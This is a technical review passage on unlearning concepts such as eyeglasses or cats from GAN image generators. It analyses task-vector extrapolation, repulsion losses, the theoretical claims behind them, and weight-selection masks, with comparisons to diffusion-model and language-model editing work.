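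Making a classifier forget a task only requires making its answers wrong, but a face generator must still draw something believable where the glasses were. Ilharco and colleagues' experiment with the language model GPT-2 is a closer parallel because the model must still write fluent text. They fine-tuned a copy on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector from the original model reduced the share to 0.8% and raised perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead reduced the share only to 1.8%.

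Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to diffusion models in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*. They fine-tuned a copy of a small handwritten-digit model to draw only zeros, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model. They then searched the model's input space for prompts that still produced a zero. Subtraction made zeros less likely even for the most effective prompts, while a method trained to suppress zeros only for the zero's own prompt left many other prompts that worked. This is encouraging for GANs, which have no prompt to block, so an edit must remove the concept for every latent code. They also found that subtracting too much of the change harms the model's other abilities.

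Researchers have since relaxed both main requirements, a fine-tuned copy and a shared starting point. *Unmerge* (2026) constructs a vector to subtract without training on the material to be forgotten. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) transfer a task between differently built models by recording how fine-tuning changes the match between images and text prompts. When they used one model's record to remove a task from another, accuracy fell by 35.2 points on that task and by 4.5 points on a control task. Their method needs a model that compares images with text, so it doesn't apply directly to a GAN that takes only random numbers.

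### How much quality extrapolation costs

Tiwary and colleagues used extrapolation as a baseline for their full method. It removed most of each concept but usually made the images much worse:

| Concept removed | PUL | FID, unedited generator | FID, retrained without the concept | FID, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 89.54% | 5.3 | 7.58 | 11.54 |
| Hats | 94.35% | 5.3 | 6.35 | 12.18 |
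| Baldness | 94.44% | 5.3 | 7.18 | 23.44 |
| Eyeglasses | 92.80% | 5.3 | 6.50 | 23.70 |
| Cats | 90.64% | 8.1 | 12.45 | 45.89 |
| Dogs | 82.08% | 8.1 | 5.71 | 25.54 |
| Wild animals | 84.45% | 8.1 | 15.24 | 45.98 |
| Digit 1 | 95.10% | 5.4 | 4.94 | 41.39 |
| Digit 4 | 94.50% | 5.4 | 5.24 | 17.90 |
| Digit 8 | 90.90% | 5.4 | 4.80 | 45.79 |

The first four rows are for CelebA-HQ, the next three for AFHQ and the last three for MNIST.

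The retrained generators are the fairest comparison because their FID is measured against the same reduced dataset. Without cats, a retrained generator has an FID of 12.45 and the extrapolated one 45.89, so the missing cats don't explain the rise in FID. Removing bangs worsens FID the least, by about 4 points compared with retraining. The difference is about 6 points for hats and about 17 for eyeglasses, although their PUL scores are similar.

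We can't tell from these numbers why removing some concepts reduces image quality more than removing others. The digit 4 had a lower FID than eyeglasses, even though removing a whole class might require a larger change than removing an accessory. The step size t could also explain the differences, but Tiwary and colleagues don't report it. Each row shows one point on a trade-off between removal and quality, and a smaller t might give eyeglasses a much better FID with only a slightly lower PUL. A curve of PUL against FID for each concept would show whether it does.

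The high PUL scores could also be misleading, because a classifier may fail to recognise a badly distorted cat, and the damage would then count as removal. However, Tiwary and colleagues saw only minor artefacts in the published animal pictures. If those pictures are typical, part of the rise in FID may come from lost variety, which is hard to see in a few examples.

The formula for θ(t) does not account for whether the pictures still look right. The second stage of Tiwary and colleagues' method does, by training on positive samples while keeping the weights away from θ_N.

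### In what sense this locates a concept

The direction contains a number for every weight in the generator, about 30 million for a large StyleGAN2. Cherepkov and colleagues confined each direction to a single layer, so they knew which layer produced the effect. We cannot tell from the direction used here which unit, layer or input pattern produces glasses.

One could look for the weights that changed most, but the penalty makes them hard to interpret. If training settles at a point where the two parts of the loss balance, then

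θ_N,i − θ_G,i = −g_i / (2λF_i)

where g_i is the gradient of the adversarial loss for weight i at θ_N, and λ includes any overall factor on the penalty. A weight can change a lot because it has a strong effect on glasses, or because its F is low and changing it costs little. The rank-one update has a similar feature, since C⁻¹ reduces the part of the direction that would affect many other places. There it limits side effects, and here it may do the same, but a list of the largest changes would not be a list of the weights that draw glasses.

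The direction also includes everything that tends to accompany the concept in the negative samples. Suppose 50% of all generated faces are male, but 70% of faces with glasses are male. To match the negative samples, the adapted generator has to draw more men as well as more glasses, so reversing the change also makes men rarer. Tiwary and colleagues saw a similar effect with bangs, when extrapolation also changed the share of men.

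Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, measured how such overlap affects subtraction. They trained networks to tell odd from even digits in two sets of coloured digits, then tried to remove the skill for one set and keep it for the other. When colour predicted the answer in only one set, subtraction reduced accuracy on the unwanted set to 50.34%, chance level, and left it at 95.02% on the other. Any subtraction did more harm than good when colour predicted the answer in the same way in both sets, so the best step size was zero. They also proved, for a simplified one-layer transformer, that subtraction works when the two tasks are unrelated or conflict.

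Better-chosen samples might reduce the problem. An engineer could fine-tune one copy of the generator on men with glasses and another on men without, then use the difference between their weights as the direction. Much of what the two groups share would cancel. Ilharco and colleagues combined task vectors in a similar way to transfer skills between datasets, but Tiwary and colleagues did not try this with GANs. The method would work only for overlaps that someone has noticed and can sort the samples by.

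## Retraining while staying away from the concept's weights

The second stage of *Adapt then Unlearn* trains the original generator on the positive samples. A repulsion loss penalises weights close to θ_N, the weights of the adapted generator.

### The training loop

Tiwary and colleagues train the generator to lower

L′_adv + γ L_repulsion

where γ sets the strength of the repulsion. The first term is the usual GAN objective, with positive samples in place of training images.

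The procedure is short:

1. Copy the original generator and discriminator.
2. Draw a batch of positive samples and a batch of latent codes.
3. Update the discriminator to raise L′_adv.
4. Update the generator's weights θ to lower L′_adv + γ L_repulsion.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training converges.

If the concept is eyeglasses, the discriminator gets no real examples with glasses, so it learns to score faces with glasses as fake. The generator can then lower L′_adv by generating fewer such faces. The adversarial term therefore discourages the concept even with γ = 0.

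### Three repulsion losses

The ideas of repulsion and of training several adapted copies both come from work on deep ensembles. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021) added a force that pushes the members' weights apart, so that training wouldn't produce many copies of the same solution. In *Adapt then Unlearn*, the repulsion moves only one network, while θ_N stays fixed.

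Let d be the distance between θ and θ_N, the square root of the summed squared differences over all weights. Tiwary and colleagues tried three losses:

- inverse: 1/d²
- negative: −d²
- exponential: exp(−αd²)

All three fall as d grows. On their project page, Tiwary and colleagues note that any function of d² with its maximum at θ_N would do. The gradient of any such loss pushes the weights directly away from θ_N. At the first step θ equals θ_G, so the push is along θ_G − θ_N, which is exactly the direction of extrapolation. The three losses differ only in how hard they push at a given distance:

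| Loss | Strength of the push | d = 1 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 2/d³ | 2 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |
| Negative | 2d | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Exponential, α = 0.001 | 2αd exp(−αd²) | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.000009 |

The inverse loss pushes the weights away from θ_N extremely hard when they are close to it and hardly at all when they are far away. The negative loss pushes harder the further the weights are from θ_N, and it has no minimum. Suppose moving a distance s from θ_N in some direction raises the adversarial loss by ½hs². If h is less than 2γ, the negative loss falls faster than the adversarial loss rises, and the weights can keep moving in that direction indefinitely.

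The exponential loss pushes the weights away from θ_N only weakly when they are close to it. The push is strongest at a distance of d = 1/√(2α), which is 22 for α = 0.001 and 2.2 for α = 0.1, and fades beyond that. It never exceeds √(2α/e), or 0.27 for α = 0.1. This is probably why Tiwary and colleagues needed a γ between 10 and 500 for this loss, while they chose among 0.1, 1 and 10 for the other two. They varied α between 0.001 and 0.1, and adjusted these values so that training reduced both terms properly.

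The right α depends on how far apart the two generators are. If a typical weight differs by 0.01 between θ_G and θ_N, the distance over 30 million weights is about 55. With α = 0.1, the exponential loss is then exp(−300), which rounds to zero in single precision, so there is no repulsion. With α = 0.001, the loss is exp(−3), or about 0.05. D'Angelo and Fortuin set the equivalent of α from the median distance between members, and found that adapting it during training worked better than tuning one fixed value.

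### Results with StyleGAN2

Each cell gives PUL and then FID:

| Concept removed | Inverse | Negative | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 84.05% / 13.09 | 90.41% / 11.92 | 90.45% / 11.16 |
| Hats | 94.00% / 11.31 | 93.99% / 9.60 | 94.40% / 9.45 |
| Baldness | 83.51% / 12.94 | 97.13% / 14.70 | 93.97% / 11.07 |
| Eyeglasses | 75.23% / 13.12 | 83.76% / 12.81 | 93.63% / 9.66 |
| Cats | 90.93% / 20.69 | 94.28% / 16.29 | 95.76% / 16.50 |
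| Dogs | 76.53% / 9.37 | 75.33% / 8.62 | 79.21% / 9.31 |
| Wild animals | 80.96% / 22.70 | 82.82% / 17.69 | 89.09% / 19.67 |
| Digit 1 | 92.97% / 13.06 | 97.85% / 9.69 | 99.32% / 9.65 |
| Digit 4 | 90.39% / 15.54 | 93.03% / 10.50 | 96.23% / 10.24 |
| Digit 8 | 98.28% / 9.72 | 97.92% / 9.95 | 95.22% / 8.89 |

The second stage repairs most of the damage that extrapolation does. With the exponential loss, FID is 3.1 to 5.0 points above that of a retrained generator for all ten concepts, compared with 4 to 41 points under extrapolation. Removal is about as thorough as before. For eyeglasses, PUL rose from 92.80% to 93.63%, while FID fell from 23.70 to 9.66. The exception is dogs, for which removal fell slightly, from 82.08% to 79.21%. The second stage barely changed the results for bangs, where extrapolation had done little harm.

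The exponential loss had the highest PUL of the three losses for eight concepts and the lowest FID for seven. Its lead is large for eyeglasses, but some of its other leads are too small to be meaningful. For hats, the three PUL scores lie within half a point of each other, while the exponential loss's score had a standard deviation of 2.19 points between runs.

The inverse loss did worst overall, and its gradient only partly explains why. Because the gradient fades so quickly, the loss should remove less of the concept, and it did for seven of the ten concepts. But a weak gradient should also do less damage to image quality, and the inverse loss had the highest (worst) FID for eight of the ten.

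The 93.63% PUL for eyeglasses may come partly from removing faces that never had glasses. A generator retrained on data without glasses scores only 58.57%, and Tiwary and colleagues used the same classifiers to sort the samples and to score the result. If a classifier mistakes dark eye sockets for glasses, those faces go into the negative samples, training makes them rarer, and PUL rises.

The repulsion method also seems to have done less damage to other features. They compared how often other features appeared before and after removing bangs. Extrapolation had increased the number of men, but repulsion changed it only slightly. In most cases, the exponential loss disturbed other features least. They still acknowledge that removing one feature can visibly change features correlated with it.

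Part of the remaining loss of quality may come from training on generated images. When the researchers used real, labelled images for both stages, FID fell from 16.50 to 11.88 for cats and from 11.16 to 10.04 for bangs, while PUL stayed almost the same. The real datasets are much larger than the generated set, so the improvement could come from more images or from better ones. Someone with only a downloaded generator would not have these real datasets.

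### How much the repulsion adds

Since the adversarial term already discourages the concept, the obvious comparison is with a generator that trains on the positive samples and has no repulsion. Tiwary and colleagues tried three existing methods for fine-tuning a GAN on a few images. One is elastic weight consolidation, the penalty from the first stage, which here keeps important weights close to θ_G. The other two, known as CDC and RSSA, preserve correspondences between the original generator's images and those of the fine-tuned one. The cells again give PUL and FID:

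| Concept removed | Elastic weight consolidation | CDC | RSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 76.24% / 9.64 | 83.76% / 34.66 | 32.07% / 17.79 |
| Hats | 74.14% / 9.06 | 85.23% / 23.48 | 22.70% / 18.83 |
| Baldness | 55.70% / 9.32 | 90.10% / 26.96 | 31.70% / 20.35 |
| Eyeglasses | 46.51% / 9.19 | 91.65% / 36.66 | 26.21% / 22.24 |
| Cats | 90.58% / 15.30 | 28.57% / 59.76 | 66.86% / 59.88 |
| Dogs | 68.79% / 10.38 | 9.60% / 47.85 | 54.54% / 55.06 |
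| Wild animals | 73.44% / 16.32 | 6.51% / 42.17 | 43.99% / 60.95 |
| Digit 1 | 90.93% / 7.18 | 90.70% / 20.85 | 38.36% / 12.70 |
| Digit 4 | 82.78% / 9.34 | 42.39% / 17.82 | 71.96% / 25.41 |
| Digit 8 | 92.70% / 9.35 | 18.86% / 11.18 | 79.54% / 34.59 |

CDC and RSSA are poorly suited to removing a concept. They adapt a generator to a new kind of image while preserving the variety and layout of the old one, and preserving the layout of a face may well preserve the glasses we want to remove.

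Elastic weight consolidation has a lower FID than the exponential repulsion loss for eight of the ten concepts, and its FID is about one point lower on average over all ten. But it removes less of every concept. The difference in PUL is only 2.5 points for the digit 8 but 47 points for eyeglasses, where elastic weight consolidation left more than half of the faces that the classifier labelled as having glasses.

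This comparison changes two things at once, because the baseline lacks the repulsion and has a penalty that holds the weights in place. An ablation study on bangs and hats, which leaves out the repulsion, separates the two effects. For hats, plain adversarial training on the positive samples, with neither penalty nor repulsion, gave a PUL of 84.68%. Adding the exponential repulsion loss raised it to 94.40%. About half of the 20-point gap between elastic weight consolidation and the full method therefore comes from dropping the penalty, and half from the repulsion. For bangs, plain training reached 79.89% and repulsion added 10.6 points, while dropping the penalty added less than 4.

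Repulsion had little effect on image quality in these two tests. FID rose from 10.50 to 11.16 for bangs and fell from 9.66 to 9.45 for hats, and both changes are within the variation between runs.

Repulsion raised PUL by about ten points, enough to cut the remaining hats from 15.3% of the original number to 5.6% and roughly halve the remaining bangs. The positive samples alone still account for about nine tenths of the total removal in both cases. We don't know if this also holds for eyeglasses, where the gap to the baseline was largest, because the ablation study didn't include them.

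The positive samples remove most of a concept and then stall, plausibly because the few remaining examples barely affect L′_adv. With an ideal discriminator, this loss depends on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generator's images and the positive samples. The divergence measures how different two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to ln 2 (about 0.69) if they don't overlap. If 5% of the generator's images show hats and everything else matches, the divergence is 0.018. After 85% of the hats have gone, it is 0.003. Removing the rest would reduce the loss very little, and the ordinary noise of GAN training could easily hide the difference. The repulsion loss depends only on the weights, so having fewer hats left doesn't weaken it.

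If this is right, rare concepts should be the hardest to remove with positive samples alone. The results only partly support this. Elastic weight consolidation removed 83 to 93% of each digit, and each digit makes up about a tenth of its dataset. It removed only 47 to 76% of the facial features, most of which are rarer. But it also removed only 69% of the dogs, which make up about a third of the animal faces.

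The published tests also lack a control that would show whether θ_N itself matters. Such a control could repel the weights from a random point at the same distance from θ_G. If that removed as many hats, the benefit would come from perturbing the weights, and the first stage would be unnecessary. Ilharco and colleagues ran a similar control for task vectors and found that the direction mattered a great deal.

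### From distance between weights to distance between images

Tiwary and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the repulsion losses, in the form of a theorem and a claim.

The theorem rewrites the objective. It treats the weights as random, with a normal distribution q_θ centred on the current weights and another, q_N, centred on θ_N, both with the same covariance. Let p₊ be the distribution of positive samples and p_θ that of the generator's images. With an ideal discriminator, and leaving out constants, the generator then minimises one of these:

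- inverse: JSD(p₊, p_θ) + 1/KL(q_θ, q_N)
- negative: JSD(p₊, p_θ) − KL(q_θ, q_N)
- exponential: JSD(p₊, p_θ) − H(q_θ, q_N)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H the Hellinger divergence, three measures of how far apart two distributions are. Unlearning needs to bring the generator's images close to the good ones and far from the bad ones, but the second term compares distributions of weights, not of images.

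The proof gives the KL divergence between two normal distributions with identity covariance as d², but it is d²/2. The error is harmless because a variance of ½ for each weight gives exactly d². The same fix for exp(−αd²) needs a variance of 1/(8α), which is between 1.25 and 125 for the paper's values of α. StyleGAN2's convolution weights start training with a variance of 1, so a generator with random errors that large would produce noise. The normal distributions are useful for the proof but don't describe generators that anyone would use.

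The claim tries to get from weights to images using the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If we pass two distributions through the same function, the outputs can't be further apart than the inputs were. A generator turns weights into images, so for a divergence D such as KL or Hellinger,

D(p_θ, p_N) ≤ D(q_θ, q_N)

where p_N is the distribution of images from the adapted generator. Subtracting both sides from the first term reverses the inequality:

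JSD(p₊, p_θ) − D(q_θ, q_N) ≤ JSD(p₊, p_θ) − D(p_θ, p_N)

Training minimises the left side, but we would like to minimise the right side, because it compares images with images. The left side is only a lower bound on the right, so reducing it need not reduce the right side. Suppose the JSD is 0.1, the divergence between weights is 5 and the divergence between images is 0. The left side is −4.9 and the right side is 0.1. If training raises the divergence between weights to 50, the left side drops to −49.9 and the right side is still 0.1. To guarantee a low right side, training would have to minimise an upper bound on it. The inverse loss has the same problem, since 1/D(q_θ, q_N) is never larger than 1/D(p_θ, p_N).

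The inequality implies that if the weight distributions are close together, the image distributions must be too. Moving away from θ_N is therefore necessary for the images to differ, but not sufficient.

### Different weights, same function

A network with two hidden units is enough to show the gap. It computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x)

where σ is any activation function. With (w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂) = (1, 2, 3, 4), this is 3σ(x) + 4σ(2x). With (2, 1, 4, 3), it is 4σ(2x) + 3σ(x), which is the same function. Each of the four weights differs by 1, so the squared distance is 4.

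Let the first setting be θ_N. Moving to the second setting lowers the negative loss from 0 to −4, the inverse loss from infinity to 0.25, and the exponential loss with α = 0.1 from 1 to 0.67, but the output stays the same for every x.

The same holds for a generator. If we swap two channels in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, each latent code still gives the same image. A layer with 512 channels has 512! possible orderings, and the generator draws glasses equally well with any of them.

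D'Angelo and Fortuin, whose paper the repulsion idea comes from, had warned that permutations and sign flips can produce very different weights that give the same function, which creates a false impression of diversity. They therefore also tested repulsion in function space, where the force depends on the networks' outputs for a batch of inputs. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) prefers that version for the same reason. According to *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024), later ensembles apply the force to weights, features, input gradients or outputs.

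Their results suggest that the difference matters in practice. They measured how much ensemble members disagreed on unfamiliar images, relative to their disagreement on familiar ones. For networks trained on pictures of clothing, the ratio was 6.39 with no repulsion, 6.38 with the simplest repulsion between weights and 6.89 with the simplest repulsion between outputs. On CIFAR-10 the ratios were 1.67, 1.66 and 1.75. Pushing the weights apart in this way didn't make the networks behave more differently, although one of the two other weight-based variants reached 6.61 on clothing. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about a point lower with repulsion between outputs than with repulsion between weights.

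The failure would be worse for removal than for ensembles. A generator that satisfies the repulsion loss but computes the same function as the adapted one would produce mainly images with glasses, whereas an ensemble with two identical members wastes some computation.

In practice the adversarial term rules this out, because such a generator would do very badly against a discriminator trained on faces without glasses. The positive samples must therefore do more than maintain image quality. L′_adv is the only part of the objective that depends on images, so it has to ensure that moving further from θ_N produces fewer glasses and doesn't just rearrange the weights.

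The repulsion could also act directly on the images. *Targeted GAN Unlearning via Mode Suppression under Memory Budgets* uses an adversarial loss to suppress the part of the image distribution that contains the unwanted content, and combines it with low-rank changes to the weights. Pushing each image away from the adapted generator's image for the same latent code would be crude, because the two share hair, pose and background, and the loss would penalise those as well.

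### Why the starting point matters

The best reply to the permutation example is that training starts from θ_G and stays near it. Gradient descent takes small steps, and networks along the straight path between two permuted networks compute different functions. Halfway between the two settings above, the weights are (1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5) and the output is 7σ(1.5x). With ReLU, an activation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, the output for positive x drops from 11x to 10.5x and then returns to 11x. In a large generator, the pictures would probably degrade badly somewhere along the path, and L′_adv would rise sharply.

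Fine-tuning doesn't seem to rearrange channels, judging by Wu and colleagues' portrait generator. The images it produced from a fixed latent code changed smoothly during fine-tuning, with the largest visible changes early on.

Classifiers behave similarly. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) compared networks fine-tuned separately from the same pre-trained weights. Performance didn't drop along the straight line between them, which suggests that they lie in one basin, a region of weights where the loss is low throughout. By that paper's definition of a basin, extrapolating beyond its edge raises the loss, which fits the poor FID of extrapolated generators. For language tasks, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that fine-tuning from one starting point can end in a few separate basins, whose networks generalise differently. Even between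 these basins, the units of two networks matched best in their original order.

Within such a neighbourhood, the distance from θ_N is much more meaningful. The first push is along the extrapolation direction, which the extrapolation results show makes the concept rarer. Those results support the repulsion loss better than the theorem does. The exponential loss may have worked best because its push fades with distance and leaves the generator near θ_G, whereas the push of the negative loss keeps growing.

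The reply is strong against permutations, but weights can also change in small, continuous steps without changing the images. In StyleGAN2, demodulation cancels any change in a kernel's overall scale. Take a layer with 512 input channels, 256 output channels, 3 × 3 neighbourhoods and weights with a typical size of 1. Scaling the whole kernel up by 10% moves the weights by about 109, twice the distance of 55 in the earlier example, but the images stay almost the same. The adversarial loss is flat along this direction, so nothing opposes the part of the repulsion that points that way. An engineer could check for this by normalising each output channel's kernel before computing d, so that changes in scale no longer count towards the distance.

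A drawback of staying local is that further training may bring the glasses back, as it might after extrapolation. *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, found something similar in image classifiers that had unlearned particular training examples. Accuracy on those examples had fallen to about 50%, but it recovered to nearly 100% after further training on only the remaining data. If GANs behave like this, fine-tuning an edited face generator on portraits without glasses could bring the glasses back. *Adapt then Unlearn* measures removal right after training and doesn't test what happens when training continues.

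### What the authors leave open

Tiwary and colleagues didn't test the method on toxic or explicit content because they had no dataset with suitable labels. They argue that bangs, baldness and hats are still a fair test, since these features are subtle and bound up with gender and appearance. This is true of bangs and baldness. But a classifier can label each of their concepts with a single word, and violent content takes many more forms than a hat does. With only a few dozen negative samples, the adapted generator might learn only some of those forms.

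They also leave rigorous guarantees to future work. For now, an engineer using the method has to generate a large sample afterwards and count how often the concept still appears.

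## Restricting the edit to some of the weights

The repulsion method can change every weight in the generator. Freezing most of them might reduce collateral loss, but someone then has to decide which weights stay free. In code this decision is a mask m, with a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each that may not. A training step becomes

θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ ∇L)

where η is the learning rate and L the training loss.

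### Three ways to choose the weights

The simplest rule selects weights by their position in the network. CF-k freezes all but the last k layers and trains those further on data without the concept. EU-k trains the same layers but first resets them to random values, which erases what they had learned. Goel and colleagues designed both methods for image classifiers, where the last layers turn features into class labels.

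L1-sparse, which Jia and colleagues also designed for classifiers, goes by sparsity. It freezes nothing and adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

L = L′_adv + λ Σ |θ_i|

The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same strength λ, whatever the weight's size. Weights that the network doesn't need for the remaining data should shrink to zero, including any it used only for the concept.

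Because StyleGAN2 uses demodulation, training can lower the penalty by shrinking whole kernels without bringing any weight to zero. The size of a weight may be a poor guide to its effect in diffusion models too. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that halving the weights of the layers that take the prompt as input had a negligible effect on generated cats, while a small rotation of the same weights clearly changed the cats.

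The third rule, saliency, picks weights by their gradient on the concept. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, proposed this procedure:

1. Choose a loss ℓ_f for the concept's images and compute its gradient at the original weights.
2. Set m_i = 1 if |∂ℓ_f/∂θ_i| ≥ γ, and m_i = 0 otherwise.
3. Train the model to drop the concept, updating only the weights with m_i = 1.

γ is usually the median, so half the weights can change. For a diffusion model, ℓ_f is the ordinary training loss on images of the concept. A GAN has no such loss, but an engineer could use a classifier's eyeglasses score on generated images, or the discriminator-based estimate of Fisher information used in elastic weight consolidation.

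A softer version of SalUn drops the mask and penalises Σ|θ_i − θ_G,i|, the total absolute change in the weights. Each step then shrinks every proposed change by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.01, a change of 0.03 becomes 0.02 and a change of 0.004 becomes zero. The penalty selects which weights to edit because it pulls them towards their original values, whereas L1-sparse pulls them towards zero. In a test on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the softer version differed from a retrained classifier by an average of 2.19 points over four measures, compared with 1.15 points for the hard mask.

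### Position and sparsity on StyleGAN2

Tiwary and colleagues used CF-k, EU-k and L1-sparse as baselines, training on the positive samples with k = 10. Each cell gives PUL and then FID:

| Concept removed | CF-k | EU-k | L1-sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 18.60% / 9.65 | 20.08% / 9.03 | 75.78% / 16.20 |
| Hats | 15.22% / 9.58 | 17.96% / 9.40 | 59.01% / 8.61 |
| Baldness | 48.17% / 9.30 | 52.18% / 9.03 | 67.26% / 16.27 |
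| Eyeglasses | 16.41% / 9.49 | 16.41% / 9.39 | 82.30% / 15.95 |
| Cats | 15.74% / 42.91 | 16.08% / 43.21 | 86.25% / 25.73 |
| Dogs | 13.12% / 64.50 | 10.30% / 32.69 | 68.21% / 19.54 |
| Digit 1 | 18.60% / 92.88 | 31.77% / 15.34 | 91.84% / 22.17 |
| Digit 4 | 7.71% / 33.61 | 17.59% / 8.80 | 94.16% / 23.24 |
| Digit 8 | 16.03% / 36.67 | 21.66% / 8.92 | 95.42% / 22.23 |

Training only the last ten layers left most of nearly every concept in place. On faces it at least did little damage, but on animals and digits CF-k managed to ruin the images without removing much. (Its PUL for bangs and for the digit 1 is identical down to the standard deviation of 2.30, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

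L1-sparse removed far more, but probably not because of the sparsity, since plain training on the same positive samples without the L1 penalty had removed even more for hats and bangs.

Tiwary and colleagues conclude that methods made for classifiers don't suit generators. That is fair, but their results provide little evidence about localisation, because they didn't locate the concepts before choosing which weights to edit. The mask covered the last ten layers for hats and cats alike. Classifiers turn pixels into labels, so their last layers are the obvious place to remove a class. A generator produces pixels, and its last layers mostly set colour and texture. If the frozen layers have already set the shape of a pair of glasses, the trainable layers can only cover the glasses with other colours and textures.

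The digit results are also hard to explain. A StyleGAN2 for 32 × 32 images has seven main convolutions and four layers that convert activations to colours, so a mask over the last ten would freeze at most one of these eleven layers. EU-k would then have retrained almost all of the image-producing network from scratch on samples without the digit 1, but two thirds of the 1s remained. Tiwary and colleagues don't say how they counted layers. A fairer test of localisation would unfreeze the layers where ablation or a rank-one edit had already worked for that concept.

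### Does finding a concept show where to edit?

The sharpest test of this assumption comes from language models. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the layers that seem to hold a fact are the best ones to edit. They located facts by causal tracing, which goes like this:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal activations and the probability of "Seattle", here 0.923.
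2. Add noise to the words that name the subject, which cuts the probability to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again with the original activations restored in a few adjacent layers, and see how much of the probability returns.

The tracing effect is the share that returns:

(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

They then took 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew and replaced each with a false one, using the rank-one update of Meng and colleagues at nine different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice, edits worked slightly less well when tracing had found more of the fact there.

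The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because the update's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance is probably between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with three other editing methods and four other goals, one of which was to erase a fact without supplying a new one. Tracing still added at most 3.2 points there, even though the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and I find that result hard to dismiss.

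Their explanation is that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others hold.

In GANs too, the best place to change a concept may not be where it shows up. Hase and colleagues got the same result when they located facts by zeroing activations, a method they took from Bau and colleagues' work on units. So even if ablating certain units removes trees, their weights may not be the best ones to fine-tune.

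The explanation applies less well to StyleGAN2. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum, so later layers can easily override earlier ones. StyleGAN2's generator sums only the colour images, and each convolution computes new features from those of the previous layer. The result also isn't evidence against permanent ablation, where the test and the edit are the same operation. If zeroing 20 units removes the trees, that edit works, even if a better one exists elsewhere in the network.

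Later work on language models has mostly refined the warning. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests that the kind of localisation matters, and that edits should last longer in the layers that look up a fact than in those that pass it to the output. For a face generator, this would mean editing the layers where the signal for glasses first arises rather than those that draw the frames. *CLUE* (2025) found that methods that target located neurons preserved other abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the methods it compared also differ in how they train.

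All of these studies are limited because nobody knows where a trained network stores something. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing localisation methods with each other only measures whether they agree, so it fixes the storage location before the model sees the data. In a similar controlled experiment, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) identified the location accurately, but knowing the location didn't predict which intervention would work better.

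Some collateral loss may not depend on which weights are edited. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Under all three algorithms, models that kept concepts more separate lost less of what they were meant to retain. If a generator uses the same weights for beards and for male faces, no mask can separate the two.

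### Selecting weights in newer image generators

Most recent work of this kind concerns diffusion models. *Forget-It-All* (2026) compares neurons' responses to prompts with and without the concept, then masks the neurons that respond specifically to it. This addresses a weakness of SalUn's rule, which can select a weight with a large gradient for glasses even if its gradient for noses is equally large. A GAN has no prompts, but its negative and positive samples could be compared in the same way.

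In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) object that SalUn computes its mask only once. They observed that the neurons tied to a concept change at every step of fine-tuning, so a fixed mask soon goes out of date. Their method, TRuST, reselects the neurons at each step, using the gradient of a score for how well the image matches the prompt. It converged in up to 22 times fewer steps than the best earlier method, and FID changed by only 0.016.

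The score used to select neurons mattered, as did updating the mask. Selecting neurons by the kind of loss SalUn uses, while still updating the mask, made removal take more than five times as many steps. However, updating the mask weakens the original reason for having one, because the weights changed over a whole run can add up to a much larger share of the network than the mask covers at any one step.

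An edit can also go badly even when the concept is located precisely. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) used sparse-autoencoder features to find the image patches that contained a concept, and the features marked the object closely. Turning those features down could corrupt the image. Using them only to find the patches, and then replacing the patches, gave cleaner results.

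The closest case to a GAN is a one-step generator, which also turns random numbers into an image in a single pass. Choi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, adapted SalUn to two such generators trained on CIFAR-10 to remove cars, frogs and ships in turn. On one generator, SalUn averaged a PUL of 60.82% and raised FID from 4.64 to 42.02. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the concept, reached a PUL of 74.21% with an FID of 147.00. SalUn damaged image quality much less, but it also uses a different loss, so the mask may not explain the difference. Choi and colleagues' own method has no saliency mask and did better than both, with a PUL of 85.51% and an FID of 6.96.

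### Located weights against random ones

To isolate the mask's effect, one has to compare it with a random mask of the same size and keep everything else fixed. Fan and colleagues tried random masks on a diffusion model trained to forget airplanes. Some images came out as noise, and other classes looked worse than with the saliency mask. They showed only a few sample images and gave no scores for the random masks.

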